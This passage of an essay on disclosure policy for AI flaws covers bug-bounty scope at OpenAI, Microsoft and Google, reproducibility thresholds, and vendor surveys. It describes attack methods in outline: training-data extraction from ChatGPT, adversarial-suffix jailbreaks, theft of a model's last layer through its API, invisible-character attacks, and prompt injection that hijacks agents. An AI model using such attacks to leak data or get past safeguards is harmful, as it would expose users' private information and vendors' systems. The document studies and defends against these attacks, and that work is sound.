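The program also required reporters to keep a flaw confidential until OpenAI allowed them to publish. Katie Moussouris, founder of Luta Security, told TechTarget that this was "shortsighted" and that the public should hear about any risks OpenAI chose not to fix. In a 2024 version of the rules, OpenAI aimed to give permission within 90 days. This resembles the customary disclosure deadline, but OpenAI would still decide whether the finder could publish.

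### Is a jailbreak a discrete bug?

A bug bounty normally pays only the first person to report each flaw, so the vendor must be able to tell whether two reports describe the same one. Suppose two people use differently worded prompts to get a chatbot to write a letter it is supposed to refuse to write. They may have found one weakness or two, and the vendor may be unable to tell which, even after studying both reports. If OpenAI paid its $200 minimum for each of a thousand rewordings, it would spend $200,000 and its chatbot could still have the weakness.

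Google had the same difficulty. In *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, Brown and Jaycox (2024) cite it as one of their reasons for not paying for jailbreaks, along with the possibility that any given model has infinitely many. They add that harm confined to the user's own session is hard to judge.

One objection to OpenAI's argument is that ordinary bugs aren't always so discrete. OpenAI's first fix for the account takeover blocked one form of the attack, and Fathi found others, much as people reword a jailbreak to get past a filter. But Fathi and OpenAI could then find what the variants had in common and remove it, which nobody can yet do for jailbreaks in general. Being "discrete" therefore seems to be a matter of degree, but whether a flaw can be "directly fixed" still separates the two cases fairly well.

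A more serious objection is that a report can be useful even if the vendor can't fix the problem right away. A forum post, *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, argues that developers could use such reports to check that later models resist the same attack, or to decide that a model is too risky to keep offering. Another post, *Recommendation*, proposes bounties and responsible disclosure as a healthier alternative to the existing practice, in which companies released a system and people on Twitter competed to make it misbehave. OpenAI seems to have accepted part of this, since it asked people to report model problems through its form and said its researchers would use the reports to improve the model, but it declined to pay for them. Someone with a striking jailbreak could get attention by posting it publicly, and without payment they had little reason to use the form instead.

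Piao and colleagues are uneasy with the argument's implication that vendors are selling products they admit they can never fix, or at least not directly. In the vendors' favor, they also point out that a spell-checker will correct the spelling of an abusive letter, and nobody could submit that as a bug. On this view, the new thing about AI is how much harm people expect its makers to prevent.

OpenAI's argument is a good reason not to pay a set price for every jailbreak. It is a weaker reason to pay for none, because a vendor can define a task narrowly enough to tell whether someone has succeeded, as OpenAI and Anthropic later did in invitation-only programs.

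### Microsoft and Google look at the consequences

On October 12, 2023, Microsoft announced an AI bounty of up to $15,000 (Microsoft, 2023). The program first covered Bing Chat and Bing's other AI features, including those built into Edge and Skype. According to MSPoweruser's *Microsoft launches AI bounty program to find vulnerabilities*, the findings Microsoft wanted included ways to reveal Bing's internal prompts and to bypass the restrictions on its chats. Kevin Liu had revealed Bing's internal prompt in February and received publicity but no payment.

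He might not have earned anything under the new rules either. Microsoft paid $6,000 to $15,000 for a critical flaw, depending on the quality of the report, and $2,000 to $6,000 for an important one, but nothing for flaws of moderate or low severity. Since the Sydney leak did little harm, Microsoft could easily have rated it too low to pay for. According to SecurityWeek, the flaw also had to be reproducible in the latest version of the product, and the program covered only technical vulnerabilities. Microsoft later relaxed the severity rule for Copilot, the new name for Bing Chat. *Exciting updates to the Copilot AI bounty program* (2025) offers up to $5,000 for moderate flaws because these can also have significant effects.

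Two weeks after Microsoft, on October 26, Google (2023) published a much more detailed list. For most types of flaw, it accepts one version and rejects another:

| Type of flaw | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulating a model with prompts | Hidden injections that change a victim's account or property, or that affect decisions about users | Jailbreaks and false answers in the reporter's own session |
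| Leaked system prompt | If the prompt contains sensitive information | If it doesn't |
| Leaked training data | Sensitive, non-public material | Public or harmless material |
| Stolen model | Exact design or weights (the learned numbers) of a confidential model | An approximate copy, or a model that isn't confidential |

Whether a flaw qualifies under Google's list depends mostly on whether it harms someone other than the person typing or loses Google something valuable. This test is more useful to a reporter than OpenAI's, because it's usually easier to see who gets hurt than to guess whether an engineer could fix the cause. A hidden line in a CV would qualify if the screening tool were Google's and its output determined what happened to applicants. Google would have rejected a leak like Bing's unless it considered the leaked rules sensitive.

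The test is weak because a jailbreak can hurt people outside the chat, such as the target of a harassing letter. Google doesn't deny this. Brown and Jaycox write that jailbreaks have real negative effects, and Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, which cover the misuse of features in all kinds of products, describe such risks as "often inherent to product features". On that reasoning, Google should usually keep the feature and make it hard to misuse on a large scale. That is sensible for a comment box that spammers exploit, but a reporter can't tell from the rules how much misuse of a chatbot is acceptable.

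In its first year or so, Google's program received more than 140 reports about generative AI and paid out more than $50,000. About one report in six led a product team to change something, roughly the same share as for Google's other bounties. If Google paid only for those reports, the average payment was a little over $2,000. The similar share suggests that inviting AI reports doesn't have to overwhelm a vendor with unusable ones, at least when the scope is this narrow.

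Google also demanded less secrecy than OpenAI. Brown and Jaycox described its policy as "we buy bugs, not silence". To be paid, researchers had to give Google reasonable notice and time to fix a flaw before publishing, but Google did not try to control what they published.

In October 2025 Google moved AI flaws into a separate bounty program. The top reward was $20,000, or $30,000 with bonuses for things like report quality, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that jailbreaks and prompt injections were out of scope. This narrowed Google's 2023 coverage of prompt injection only slightly, because the program still pays for attacks that alter a victim's account or leak a victim's data, including those that use prompt injection. It pays nothing to a researcher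 who only shows that planted text can change an answer. Google directs reports about content to the feedback buttons inside its products and asks for the model used and the context, which it would need to reproduce the problem.

By then Google had paid more than $430,000 for AI flaws, up from $50,000 ten months earlier. Most of the increase probably came from an invitation-only hacking session in Tokyo in April 2025, which produced more than 70 reports and over $400,000 in rewards, according to Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review*. If both totals include the same kinds of reward, the program open to anyone had paid very little.

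### OpenAI's second program and the 50% rule

OpenAI took longer to offer money for flaws in how its models behave. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Bug Bounties for Model Vulnerabilities* (2025), a comparison from July 2025, lists as OpenAI's closest equivalent a one-off program that gave safety researchers early access to new models, with no announced payments.

On March 25, 2026, OpenAI (2026) opened a public Safety Bug Bounty for problems that could cause real harm even if they weren't security vulnerabilities. It focuses mainly on agents, versions of a chatbot that carry out tasks such as browsing websites on a user's behalf. The first item on its list of accepted reports is planted text that hijacks a victim's agent and makes it do something harmful or leak the victim's information. Under the 2023 rules, someone reporting a hijacked chatbot had to argue that the case fell under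 an exception. The new program also accepts, among other things, reports of model output that reveals proprietary information about the model's reasoning and of ways to evade an account ban.

In 2026 jailbreaks were still out of scope, but OpenAI said it might make exceptions, case by case, for flaws that lead directly to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". It had excluded all model safety issues in 2023 because they weren't discrete. Now that it was willing to judge reports individually, a researcher who could point to a particular missing check had some chance of being paid.

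The hijacking rule requires the behavior to be reproducible at least 50% of the time. Google's experience shows why a condition like this is useful. Brown and Jaycox write that when Google's staff fail to reproduce a flaw, they can't tell whether they are doing something wrong, the report is mistaken, or the flaw appears about once in a hundred attempts. A tester would need about 300 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing a flaw that rare even once. If an attack works half the time, five attempts will all fail only about 3% of the time.

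It is harder to tell whether an attack meets the condition, and OpenAI's announcement doesn't specify how many attempts to make. Suppose a researcher tries an attack 20 times and it works 12 times. The observed rate is 60%, which seems to pass. But 20 attempts is a small sample, and the true rate could be quite different. A common way to estimate the range is the 95% Wilson interval. For an observed rate p in n attempts, its two ends are

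(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p = 0.6 and n = 20, this comes to 0.584 ± 0.197, or about 39% to 78%. The result is therefore compatible with an attack that works well under half the time. To put the whole interval above 50%, the researcher would need 15 successes in 20 attempts, or 60 in 100.

OpenAI's own staff would have the same problem when they checked the report. If they made 20 attempts and accepted any attack that worked at least 10 times, they would reject an attack with a true success rate of 60% about one time in eight, and accept one with a true success rate of 40% about one time in four. These figures assume the attempts are independent and the model stays the same. But a vendor may adjust the model between the researcher's tests and its own, and Brown and Jaycox note that a flaw can disappear and reappear as training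 changes.

The 50% threshold is a poor measure of danger and makes most sense as a way to limit triage work. If 10,000 people's agents read a web page with a planted command that works 5% of the time, about 500 will follow it. OpenAI would presumably want to know about such an attack, but its rule doesn't promise the finder payment unless they first make the attack ten times as reliable, which also makes it more dangerous if it leaks. OpenAI could instead accept lower success rates and run a few hundred attempts automatically on its own systems. That would cost more for an agent than for a chatbot, since one task can involve many steps, and a low threshold would probably bring in many more weak reports.

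Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, reports that exceptional critical findings can now earn more than eight times OpenAI's 2023 maximum.

### What 264 vendors accept

OpenAI, Microsoft and Google have written more about AI flaws than most companies. To study the rest of the industry, Piao and colleagues took 264 companies from lists of AI products kept by Gartner, a market research firm, and searched for each company's disclosure policy on its website, on the main bounty platforms and through search engines. They found 168 policies and sorted the passages about AI by the kind of flaw and whether the company accepted it. Two of them classified the same 100 passages separately and mostly agreed (a Cohen's kappa of 0.816, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance).

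Besides the 36% of companies with no way to report anything, many had a policy that didn't mention AI. Only 48 companies, or 18%, had one that did. A company whose policy omits AI may still fix AI flaws. Cursor, which makes a programming assistant, has a policy that doesn't mention AI vulnerabilities, yet it has fixed a prompt injection flaw that let an attacker run code. But a researcher would have had to report the flaw without knowing how Cursor would treat the report.

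The acceptance rates come from still fewer companies, because most policies cover only some kinds of flaw:

| Kind of flaw | Policies that accept it | Policies that mention it | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to data | 9 | 9 | 100% |
| Copying a model (extraction) | 9 | 10 | 90% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 14 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 22 | 45% |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 11 | 27% |
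| Hallucinations | 1 | 7 | 14% |

The paper's introduction gives 17% for hallucinations, apparently from dividing the one policy that accepts them by the six that don't. The numbers are so small that one company changing its mind about jailbreaks would move the share that accepts them by nine percentage points, so the order of the flaws is more informative than the exact shares. Companies readily accept flaws they can describe as ordinary security breaches, and are more reluctant the more a complaint concerns what the model says.

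Only two companies, including OpenAI, said they turned reports away because the flaws could not be fixed directly. Seven said the model was behaving as expected, and eight wanted more evidence of harm. The "discrete bugs" argument is therefore well known but rarely used, and most refusals are based on something closer to Google's question about consequences.

Companies that accept reports of AI flaws generally pay at least as much for them as for other flaws of equal severity. Of the 33 programs that published their rewards for AI flaws, 20 paid the same, nine usually paid more and four paid less.

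Piao and colleagues also used archived copies to trace how the policies had changed. Tripadvisor was the first to mention AI, in December 2018, when it ruled out attacks on its AI systems. Seven companies changed their AI rules in 2023, and at least twenty did in 2024. Piao and colleagues also list Asana, which makes project management software, as accepting reports of "prompt injection" in 2020, but that date looks wrong because it is about two years before the first known use of the term. The study, presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2026, covers changes up to August 2025, before Google started its separate AI program and OpenAI started its Safety Bug Bounty.

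The researchers then compared the policies with 320 incidents involving these vendors in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures. Discrimination and toxic content made up 26% of the incidents, and misinformation another 15%. Security vulnerabilities and failures of capability or reliability together made up 29%. The database relies heavily on press reports, and journalists are more likely to hear about an offensive chatbot than a quietly repaired data leak, so the true split is probably more even. But the failures the public notices most are often ones that few companies will pay anyone to report.

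## Training data extracted from ChatGPT (2023): a 90-day deadline for a model flaw

Companies are least willing to accept reports about a model's output, so a researcher who finds a flaw there may have no bounty rules or timetable to follow. In 2023, ten researchers from Google DeepMind and several universities found that ChatGPT would reproduce passages from its training data, including strangers' contact details. They still handled the flaw like a software vulnerability, telling OpenAI on August 30 and publishing 90 days later, on November 28.

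### What ChatGPT had memorized

Language models store some passages of their training text word for word. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues called a training passage "extractably memorized" if someone without access to the training data can write a prompt that makes the model output the passage verbatim, not just a close paraphrase.

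ChatGPT at first seemed to have memorized almost nothing. The researchers generated 50 million tokens with a method that had worked on other models, and only 0.02% of them belonged to copied passages. The method relied on a model continuing whatever text it received, but OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to answer as an assistant instead. The researchers then found an odd, repetitive request that eventually made ChatGPT stop answering as an assistant and produce what looked like random web text. With the most effective version of the request, more than 5% of the output was copied.

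A chatbot can invent a convincing email signature, so the researchers had to show that the text was real. OpenAI keeps its training data secret, so they combined four large public collections of text, about 9 terabytes in total, and built an index to search them quickly. They counted output as memorized if at least 50 tokens in a row exactly matched text in the collections. To choose that length, they checked news articles newer than the collections, found no overlap longer than 25 tokens apart from direct quotations, and doubled that number to be safe.

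Matches by chance are therefore very unlikely, but the method misses a lot. When the researchers searched Google by hand for 494 pieces of output, they found 150 of them on the web, while the automatic check had found only 70.

The team recovered more than 10,000 different passages for about $200 in fees. The longest, a website's terms of service, had over 4,000 characters. Others included whole poems, computer code and a bitcoin address. The team checked 15,000 outputs for personal information and found that 16.9% contained memorized details such as phone numbers or email addresses. The team also estimated that an attacker with more money could extract about a gigabyte, but that figure is much less certain because it assumes that ChatGPT would keep producing new passages at roughly the rate of GPT-Neo 6B, a public model.

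The check could confirm only text already in public collections, which limited the harm the team could prove. Much of what the team recovered from ChatGPT might not have qualified under Google's bounty rules, which excluded public material. But a model trained on medical records or customers' emails could leak text that had never been public in the same way.

### The 90 days

*Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*, a post by the same team, gives the timeline. Milad Nasr noticed ChatGPT's strange behavior on July 11 while working on an unrelated paper. The team didn't understand what it had found until July 31, when it first matched long stretches of output to a public dataset. It sent OpenAI a draft paper about the flaw 30 days later. The post describes this as quick, but the team could have warned OpenAI weeks earlier without waiting for a draft.

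Nasr and colleagues explain the embargo's 90-day length only by saying that they followed standard disclosure timelines. They did not adjust the period for a language model. Several of them worked for Google DeepMind, a competitor of OpenAI, and by using the customary period they avoided any suspicion that they had picked a date to suit Google.

The researchers said they published because they believed that disclosure was safe by then and that the security of training data needed more attention. They also wanted to warn developers not to use language models for privacy-sensitive purposes without "extreme safeguards".

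The embargo held partly through luck. In early August, before OpenAI had the report, several other people independently noticed the same strange behavior, and at least one posted about it on Twitter. Like Nasr at first, they didn't realize some of the text was training data. Anyone who searched the web for a few of the odder sentences might have worked it out.

OpenAI used the time it had. The paper thanks the company for helping to mitigate the vulnerability, and ChatGPT refused the request when 404 Media tried to repeat the attack for its article *Google Researchers' Attack Convinces ChatGPT to Reveal Its Training Data*.

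### Blocking an exploit and fixing a vulnerability

The team didn't consider the problem solved. Its post distinguishes a vulnerability from an exploit, which is a particular attack that uses the vulnerability. For example, a website that is open to SQL injection might reject any input containing the command to delete a table. That stops one exploit, but an attacker can send a different command.

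ChatGPT's vulnerability was that the model had memorized a great deal of text and could stop behaving like an assistant. The request to repeat a word was an exploit of that vulnerability. OpenAI could block the exploit by training the model to refuse such requests or by filtering them out, but neither measure would remove the memorized text. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) makes the same distinction between a flaw in a system and the specific attack that someone finds.

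In one of the paper's experiments, the researchers took the 1,000 longest passages that ChatGPT had reproduced, gave the model all but the last 50 tokens of each, and asked for the rest. ChatGPT completed only 3.5% of them exactly, although it had already produced every one. A related OpenAI model without the conversational training completed 75%. The chat training had apparently hidden the memorized text without erasing it. OpenAI could therefore have run a sensible test after its fix, seen almost no leaks, and still had the same passages in the model.

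Fixing the vulnerability would probably have required a new model, and nobody had a proven way to build one without the flaw. Models tend to memorize text that appears many times in their training data, but when Nasr and colleagues tested models whose makers had deleted the duplicates, the total amount of extractable text was only slightly lower.

*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025), the peer-reviewed version of the work, describes two attacks that undo a model's safety training and recover thousands of passages of training data, up from one attack in the 2023 paper. New attacks have also followed earlier ones in prompt injection. In September 2025 the security company Radware disclosed ShadowLeak, an attack that stole data through ChatGPT's research agent. OpenAI blocked it, but Radware soon got a modified version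 to work with modest effort, according to *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack*.

### A few days' warning about adversarial suffixes

In July 2023, four months before the ChatGPT paper came out, another team gave vendors far less notice of a flaw that was harder to fix. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, automated the search for jailbreaks. Their program looks for an adversarial suffix, a string of characters that makes a model comply with a forbidden request when added to the end of the request. The search needs access to a model's internal numbers, so the team ran it on models that anyone can download, then tried the resulting strings on commercial chatbots, whose internals they couldn't see.

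Many of the strings worked there too. At best, they succeeded on 86.6% of the test requests for GPT-3.5, 66% for Google's PaLM 2, close to 50% for GPT-4 and Claude 1, and only about 2% for Claude 2. Zou and colleagues suspect that the attack worked so well on GPT-3.5 because Vicuna, one of the models they used to find the strings, was trained on ChatGPT's answers. They also noticed that Claude's chat website seemed to filter requests before the model processed them, which may have made Claude look more resistant than it was.

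The team shared its results with OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic before publication. Metz (2023) reported in The New York Times that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had heard about them "earlier in the week", and the paper came out on a Thursday, so these companies had a few days at most. Willison (2023) tried one of the published examples on ChatGPT on the day of publication, and it still worked.

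Zou and colleagues released their method and code in full. They argued that the techniques were simple, that similar ones had already been published, and that any dedicated team would eventually find them. Handwritten jailbreaks were also circulating widely, so they expected the release to add little harm for the time being. They thought the danger would grow as companies let language models take actions on their own, and wanted people to understand the risk before then.

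These are good reasons to publish, but they don't explain the hurry. According to WIRED, the companies blocked the published strings soon afterward, so a few more weeks' notice would have let them do this before publication. The team may have thought that blocking them first would matter little, because the program could produce new strings faster than anyone could block them. Zico Kolter, one of the researchers, sent WIRED some strings that still worked on ChatGPT and Bard and said, "We have thousands of these." According to Metz, the team had kept some strings private to limit misuse, but this probably achieved little, since anyone with the code could generate more.

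A full 90 days wouldn't have been enough time for a real fix. The paper notes that researchers had worked on similar attacks against image recognition for about a decade without finding a practical solution. *Stronger Universal and Transferable Attacks by Suppressing Refusals* (Huang, Shah and colleagues, April 2025) reported that a later attack of this kind still worked on newer models, succeeding 76% of the time on GPT-4o.

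### A model flaw that vendors could fix in the interface

The 90-day deadline worked much better for a flaw that allowed outsiders to steal part of a model. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, recovered the last layer of several OpenAI models through the ordinary API. To choose the next token, a model first produces an internal list of h numbers. The last layer, a table of numbers W, turns this list into one score for each of the l tokens in the vocabulary:

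scores = W · g(p),

where g(p) is the internal list for a prompt p. The value of h is usually a few thousand, while l may be 100,000. Every set of scores is therefore a mixture of only h basic patterns. If an outsider collects the scores for enough prompts, each new set eventually turns out to be a combination of earlier ones. The number of independent sets stops growing at h, which reveals the width of the model, a figure that companies often keep secret. With more work, the same data reveals W itself, up to a mathematical transformation that an outsider can't undo.

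The API didn't return all the scores directly, so the team reconstructed them by combining two features, one that let developers raise or lower the score of chosen tokens and one that reported the probabilities of the most likely tokens. Recovering the whole last layer of two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage, cost less than $20.

The researchers were unusually careful with OpenAI's models. They got permission before extracting anything, checked the results with the company and then deleted the data. They published the widths of three models that OpenAI had retired, but withheld those of the GPT-3.5 models at the company's request. They also did not extract the full last layer of GPT-3.5, which they estimated would cost between $2,000 and $8,000.

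According to the project's web page, also titled *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), the researchers first had a working attack in November 2023 and reported it to vendors in December. They told every service they knew to be vulnerable and several that might be vulnerable to variants of the attack. Google changed its API after the 90 days, OpenAI followed on March 3, and the researchers published later that month. They write that they worked with the affected vendors to put protections in place before publication, so they seem to have cared more about the fix than the exact date.

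The vendors could act without retraining their models because the weakness was in how the API reported scores, not in anything the models had learned. Their changes made the attack harder and more expensive, but still possible, and some developers lost features they had used for legitimate purposes. Secrecy also did the public little harm in this case. OpenAI and Google were protecting their own trade secrets, and people who used ChatGPT during those months lost nothing by not knowing the model's width.

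Even so, the flaw wouldn't have stayed secret for long. Finlayson and colleagues discovered it independently at about the same time. Carlini and colleagues cite this as a reason for open discussion, because malicious people could find such a simple attack too.

### Invisible characters and unresponsive vendors

The companies that Nicholas Boucher's team had warned about invisible characters mostly did nothing. *Bad Characters* (Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues, 2021) describes ways to change a text's computer encoding without visibly changing the text. A writer can insert characters that don't show on screen, or replace a letter with a lookalike from another alphabet. The sentence looks ordinary to a reader, but the model receives different input, so it may mistranslate the sentence or fail to recognize it as hate speech.

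The same group found that similar tricks could disguise malicious computer code, an attack it called Trojan Source. The two findings allowed a rough comparison of how different industries respond to disclosure. Light Blue Touchpaper's *The Dynamics of Industry-wide Disclosure* reports that the group told four suppliers of large language systems about the first problem and nineteen suppliers of programming tools about the second. Most of the toolmakers acted, some after prodding. Among the language companies, only Google had acted by the time the group gave a talk on the subject, although Microsoft was later said to be working on a fix.

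Boucher writes in his thesis, *Deception and defense from machine learning to supply chains* (2024), that "virtually no changes" had followed more than two years after the warnings. Google was the exception, but its translation service still had one of the weaknesses. The Trojan Source disclosure, by contrast, took 99 days and led to patches for dozens of products.

Boucher suggests several reasons, including the cost of retraining, weaker press interest, and a culture in which data scientists don't expect to ship urgent patches. Security staff and machine learning staff may also each expect the other to deal with the problem. Retraining can't be the whole explanation, because the team had also proposed cleaning up the text before it reached the model, which is ordinary programming. How the team reported the problem may have mattered too. The team told people it knew at the language companies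 and didn't use their bug bounties, because it assumed such flaws would be out of scope. The comparison shows how easily machine learning companies could ignore a private warning, but it doesn't prove that they are less responsible.

### Whether a model should get more than 90 days

The best reason to give a vendor more than 90 days is that it may have to train a new model. Under a short deadline, the vendor will usually just block the one exploit in the report. Once the researchers publish, attackers learn about the underlying vulnerability and can look for other ways to exploit it. With more time, the vendor could address the vulnerability itself in its next model.

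This only helps if somebody knows the deeper fix. Memorization had partial fixes and adversarial suffixes had hardly any, so an embargo that lasted until the vulnerability was gone might never end. Meanwhile, other people would probably find the flaw, as they nearly did with ChatGPT and did with the API flaw. Boucher, who has reported flaws as a researcher, thinks the publication deadline is what pushes companies to fix their software quickly.

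Nasr and colleagues also extracted training data from models that anyone can download, and they sent early drafts to the makers of GPT-Neo, Falcon, RedPajama, Mistral and LLaMA. The makers could improve their next releases, but they couldn't recall or repair the copies people already had, which would still be vulnerable after the 90 days. This is a reason for caution about publishing a working attack on such a model at all. It is a much weaker reason for a longer deadline, since waiting helps only to the extent that people stop using the old copies. Secrecy also protects closed models less when downloadable ones are available, because anyone can keep using those to search for suffixes that work on commercial chatbots.

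A fixed deadline therefore makes more sense for warning people about a flaw than for publishing the method that triggers it. After 90 days, researchers could announce that a model outputs its training data and explain how they measured this, but withhold the prompt that causes this if the vendor hasn't blocked it yet. Without the prompt, however, other researchers can't check the result, and a vendor can more easily dismiss it. How much to withhold should depend on the potential harm. A prompt that extracts passages already on the web justifies less secrecy than a jailbreak that produces dangerous instructions.

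Academic researchers haven't settled on a common practice for disclosing flaws. *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (2025), a survey of research on attacks against language systems, found serious gaps in how the field handles it. The survey also discusses the dilemma of a peer reviewer who finds that an anonymous paper reveals a severe vulnerability in their own employer's product. Telling the company could protect many users, but would break the confidentiality the reviewer owes the authors. Authors can spare reviewers this choice by warning the vendor before submitting the paper.

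## The safe harbor letter (2024): legal risk for people who test chatbots

Unlike Carlini and colleagues, who had OpenAI's permission when they extracted part of its models, most people who tested chatbots in early 2024 had no permission from the vendor, and the terms they had accepted to get an account often prohibited the testing. For example, a tester has to request hate speech to find out whether a chatbot will write it, and vendors' usage policies generally ban such requests. On March 5, 2024, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues) proposed that AI companies promise not to sue or ban people who do this testing in good faith. (Red teaming means testing a system by attacking it as an adversary would.) Signatories of an open letter released the same day asked the companies to agree.

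### What a tester risked

The most immediate risk was losing an account. Breaking a usage policy also breaks the terms of service, which are a contract, so the company can close the account or take legal action. A researcher who loses an account may have to stop other projects that depend on it.

Two US laws added to the risk. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) lets a company sue someone who accesses a computer without authorization or exceeds their authorized access. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, such as the encryption on a DVD. Some of the software around a chatbot is probably under copyright, so a vendor might argue that a jailbreak bypasses a measure that controls access to it. Both laws also allow criminal charges in some cases.

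In 2022 the US Department of Justice announced that prosecutors should not charge people under the CFAA for good-faith security research. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a bulletin from the disclosure project disclose.io, notes that this policy was still in place in May 2026, but that it doesn't bind courts, change state law or stop companies from suing. It also covers only the search for "a security flaw or vulnerability", which may leave out tests for bias or offensive answers. Ilona Cohen, chief legal officer of the bug bounty company HackerOne, said the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research", according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*.

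### Suspensions, threats and fears

The best-documented suspensions happened at Midjourney, which makes an AI image generator. Reid Southen, an artist, reported that the generator produced images very close to copyrighted ones, and Midjourney banned him twice. He opened two more accounts to finish his study, which he published with the AI researcher Gary Marcus in January 2024. Midjourney banned those accounts too and kept the subscription fees. It also added a rule against using the service to "try to violate the intellectual property rights of others", punishable by a permanent ban or legal action. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) calls this threat "vague and untargeted" because it didn't name Southen or any particular law.

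Longpre and his coauthors also knew of researchers who had lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection. They withheld details to protect the researchers' anonymity, so outsiders can't check why the companies acted. In China, Baidu suspended an academic team's accounts after repeated failed attempts to jailbreak its chatbot Ernie, so the team left Ernie out of its main experiment.

OpenAI came closest to a legal threat in its dispute with The New York Times, which had sued it for copyright infringement. In February 2024 OpenAI asked the court to dismiss parts of the case and alleged that the newspaper had "hacked" ChatGPT to get its evidence. Researchers could reasonably wonder whether OpenAI would also call their prompts hacking, although the Times was suing the company and was not an independent tester.

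Lawsuits against good-faith testers were mostly hypothetical. The Copyright Office found no concrete example of a legal threat under section 1201 in the evidence it received, and many teams had published jailbreaks of commercial chatbots without reporting any trouble. Longpre and colleagues themselves describe OpenAI's enforcement as often lax.

Fear can still change what people study and whom they tell. The paper reports that researchers chose milder attacks over dangerous ones, tested only text because images are more provocative, or shared findings only with close contacts. These accounts come from informal conversations among the authors and their colleagues. The authors acknowledge that they heard only from people who had gone ahead with the research, so they can't tell how many others gave up.

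### Two kinds of safe harbor

The paper compares the policies of seven companies: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere. All seven had a usage policy, but only OpenAI and Anthropic explained in much detail how they enforced theirs. Google and Inflection gave users some reason when blocking a prompt. OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney let users appeal. Google, Inflection and Midjourney promised testers no legal protection. Meta and Anthropic protected only security research and reserved the sole right to decide whether a tester had acted in good faith. Cohere had no formal safe harbor but allowed deliberate attacks on its models if the tester reported any forbidden output immediately.

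Longpre and colleagues ask companies for two promises. One is a legal safe harbor, under which the company agrees not to sue. It treats the research as authorized under the CFAA, makes no claim under section 1201 and waives the parts of its terms that prohibit the testing. If someone else sues the researcher, the company makes it known that the research was done in good faith. In return, the researcher reports flaws promptly, avoids other people's data and keeps the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

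A company could keep this promise and still close the researcher's account. The paper therefore also proposes a technical safe harbor. The company would make reasonable efforts not to penalize accounts used for good-faith research, offer an appeal, and restore accounts it closed by mistake.

Neither promise would protect a tester from criminal charges. In some places it can be a crime to knowingly make a model generate certain images, even to test it, and a company can't waive that law. Longpre and colleagues want governments to issue guidance or create their own safe harbors for such cases.

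The open letter made the same two requests. Mearian reports that it had more than 150 signatures early on and lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta among the recipients. ETCentric's *Researchers Call for Safe Harbor for the Evaluation of AI Tools* lists academics, journalists, lawyers and artists among the signers. By June the letter had more than 350 signatures, according to a memo that three of the paper's authors wrote for the Federation of American Scientists.

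OpenAI made the clearest concession, before the letter came out. In late January 2024, after reading an early draft of the paper, it extended its safe harbor to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research". The authors thought this came closest to what they wanted, though they were unsure which activities it covered. They had also emailed OpenAI to ask whether its usage policy made exceptions for research, but received no answer.

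Other companies did less. According to the June memo, few of the companies that had promised the White House in 2023 to encourage outside reports of vulnerabilities had kept their word. In February 2025, *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre et al.) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection.

### The Copyright Office says no

Researchers also sought protection from the government. Every three years the US Copyright Office considers temporary exemptions to section 1201, one of which already covered good-faith security research. In 2023 Jonathan Weiss petitioned for another that would let people get around the safeguards on generative AI models to study bias. His supporters, including HackerOne and a group of academics, wanted the exemption to cover "trustworthiness" more broadly, including discrimination, sexual imagery and copyright infringement. An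 app developers' trade association and groups representing copyright owners objected, partly because they thought the wording could extend to almost any software.

In October 2024 the Register of Copyrights, Shira Perlmutter, recommended refusing the exemption, and the final rule followed her advice. A Copyright Office official said the refusal was not a judgment on the research, according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024). Perlmutter called the research socially important and thought it would probably count as fair use if it raised a copyright question at all. But she concluded that section 1201 was not the obstacle to it.

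She considered three barriers that researchers had described:

- **Accounts.** A banned researcher who opens a new account logs in with a valid password. Most district courts have held that this isn't circumvention, even if the terms of service prohibit it.
- **Rate limits.** These cap how many requests a user can send in a given time. A program that waits longer between requests is complying with the limit, and OpenAI's own documentation explains how to write one.
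- **Safeguards against harmful output.** Section 1201 protects measures that require something like a password or a decryption key before giving access to a work. A chatbot's safeguards don't, because a nearly infinite variety of ordinary prompts will get an answer. The system also processes a jailbreak prompt like any other text.

Perlmutter also found that vendors' control of their platforms would block the research even with an exemption. As evidence, she quoted Longpre and colleagues, who had written that legal safe harbors "still do not prevent account suspensions". They had meant this as a reason to add a technical safe harbor, but it also supported the view that changing copyright law was the wrong solution.

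The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a federal agency that the Register has to consult, supported an exemption. It agreed with Perlmutter about accounts and rate limits but thought that some jailbreaks would violate section 1201, such as a prompt that extracts a system prompt from a model trained not to reveal it. If so, Kevin Liu might have broken the law when he got Bing Chat to print its rules. The agency's example is stronger than most because a system prompt is a piece of writing that the developer tried to keep from users. Perlmutter still thought jailbreak prompts were unlikely to violate the section, at least on the evidence before her.

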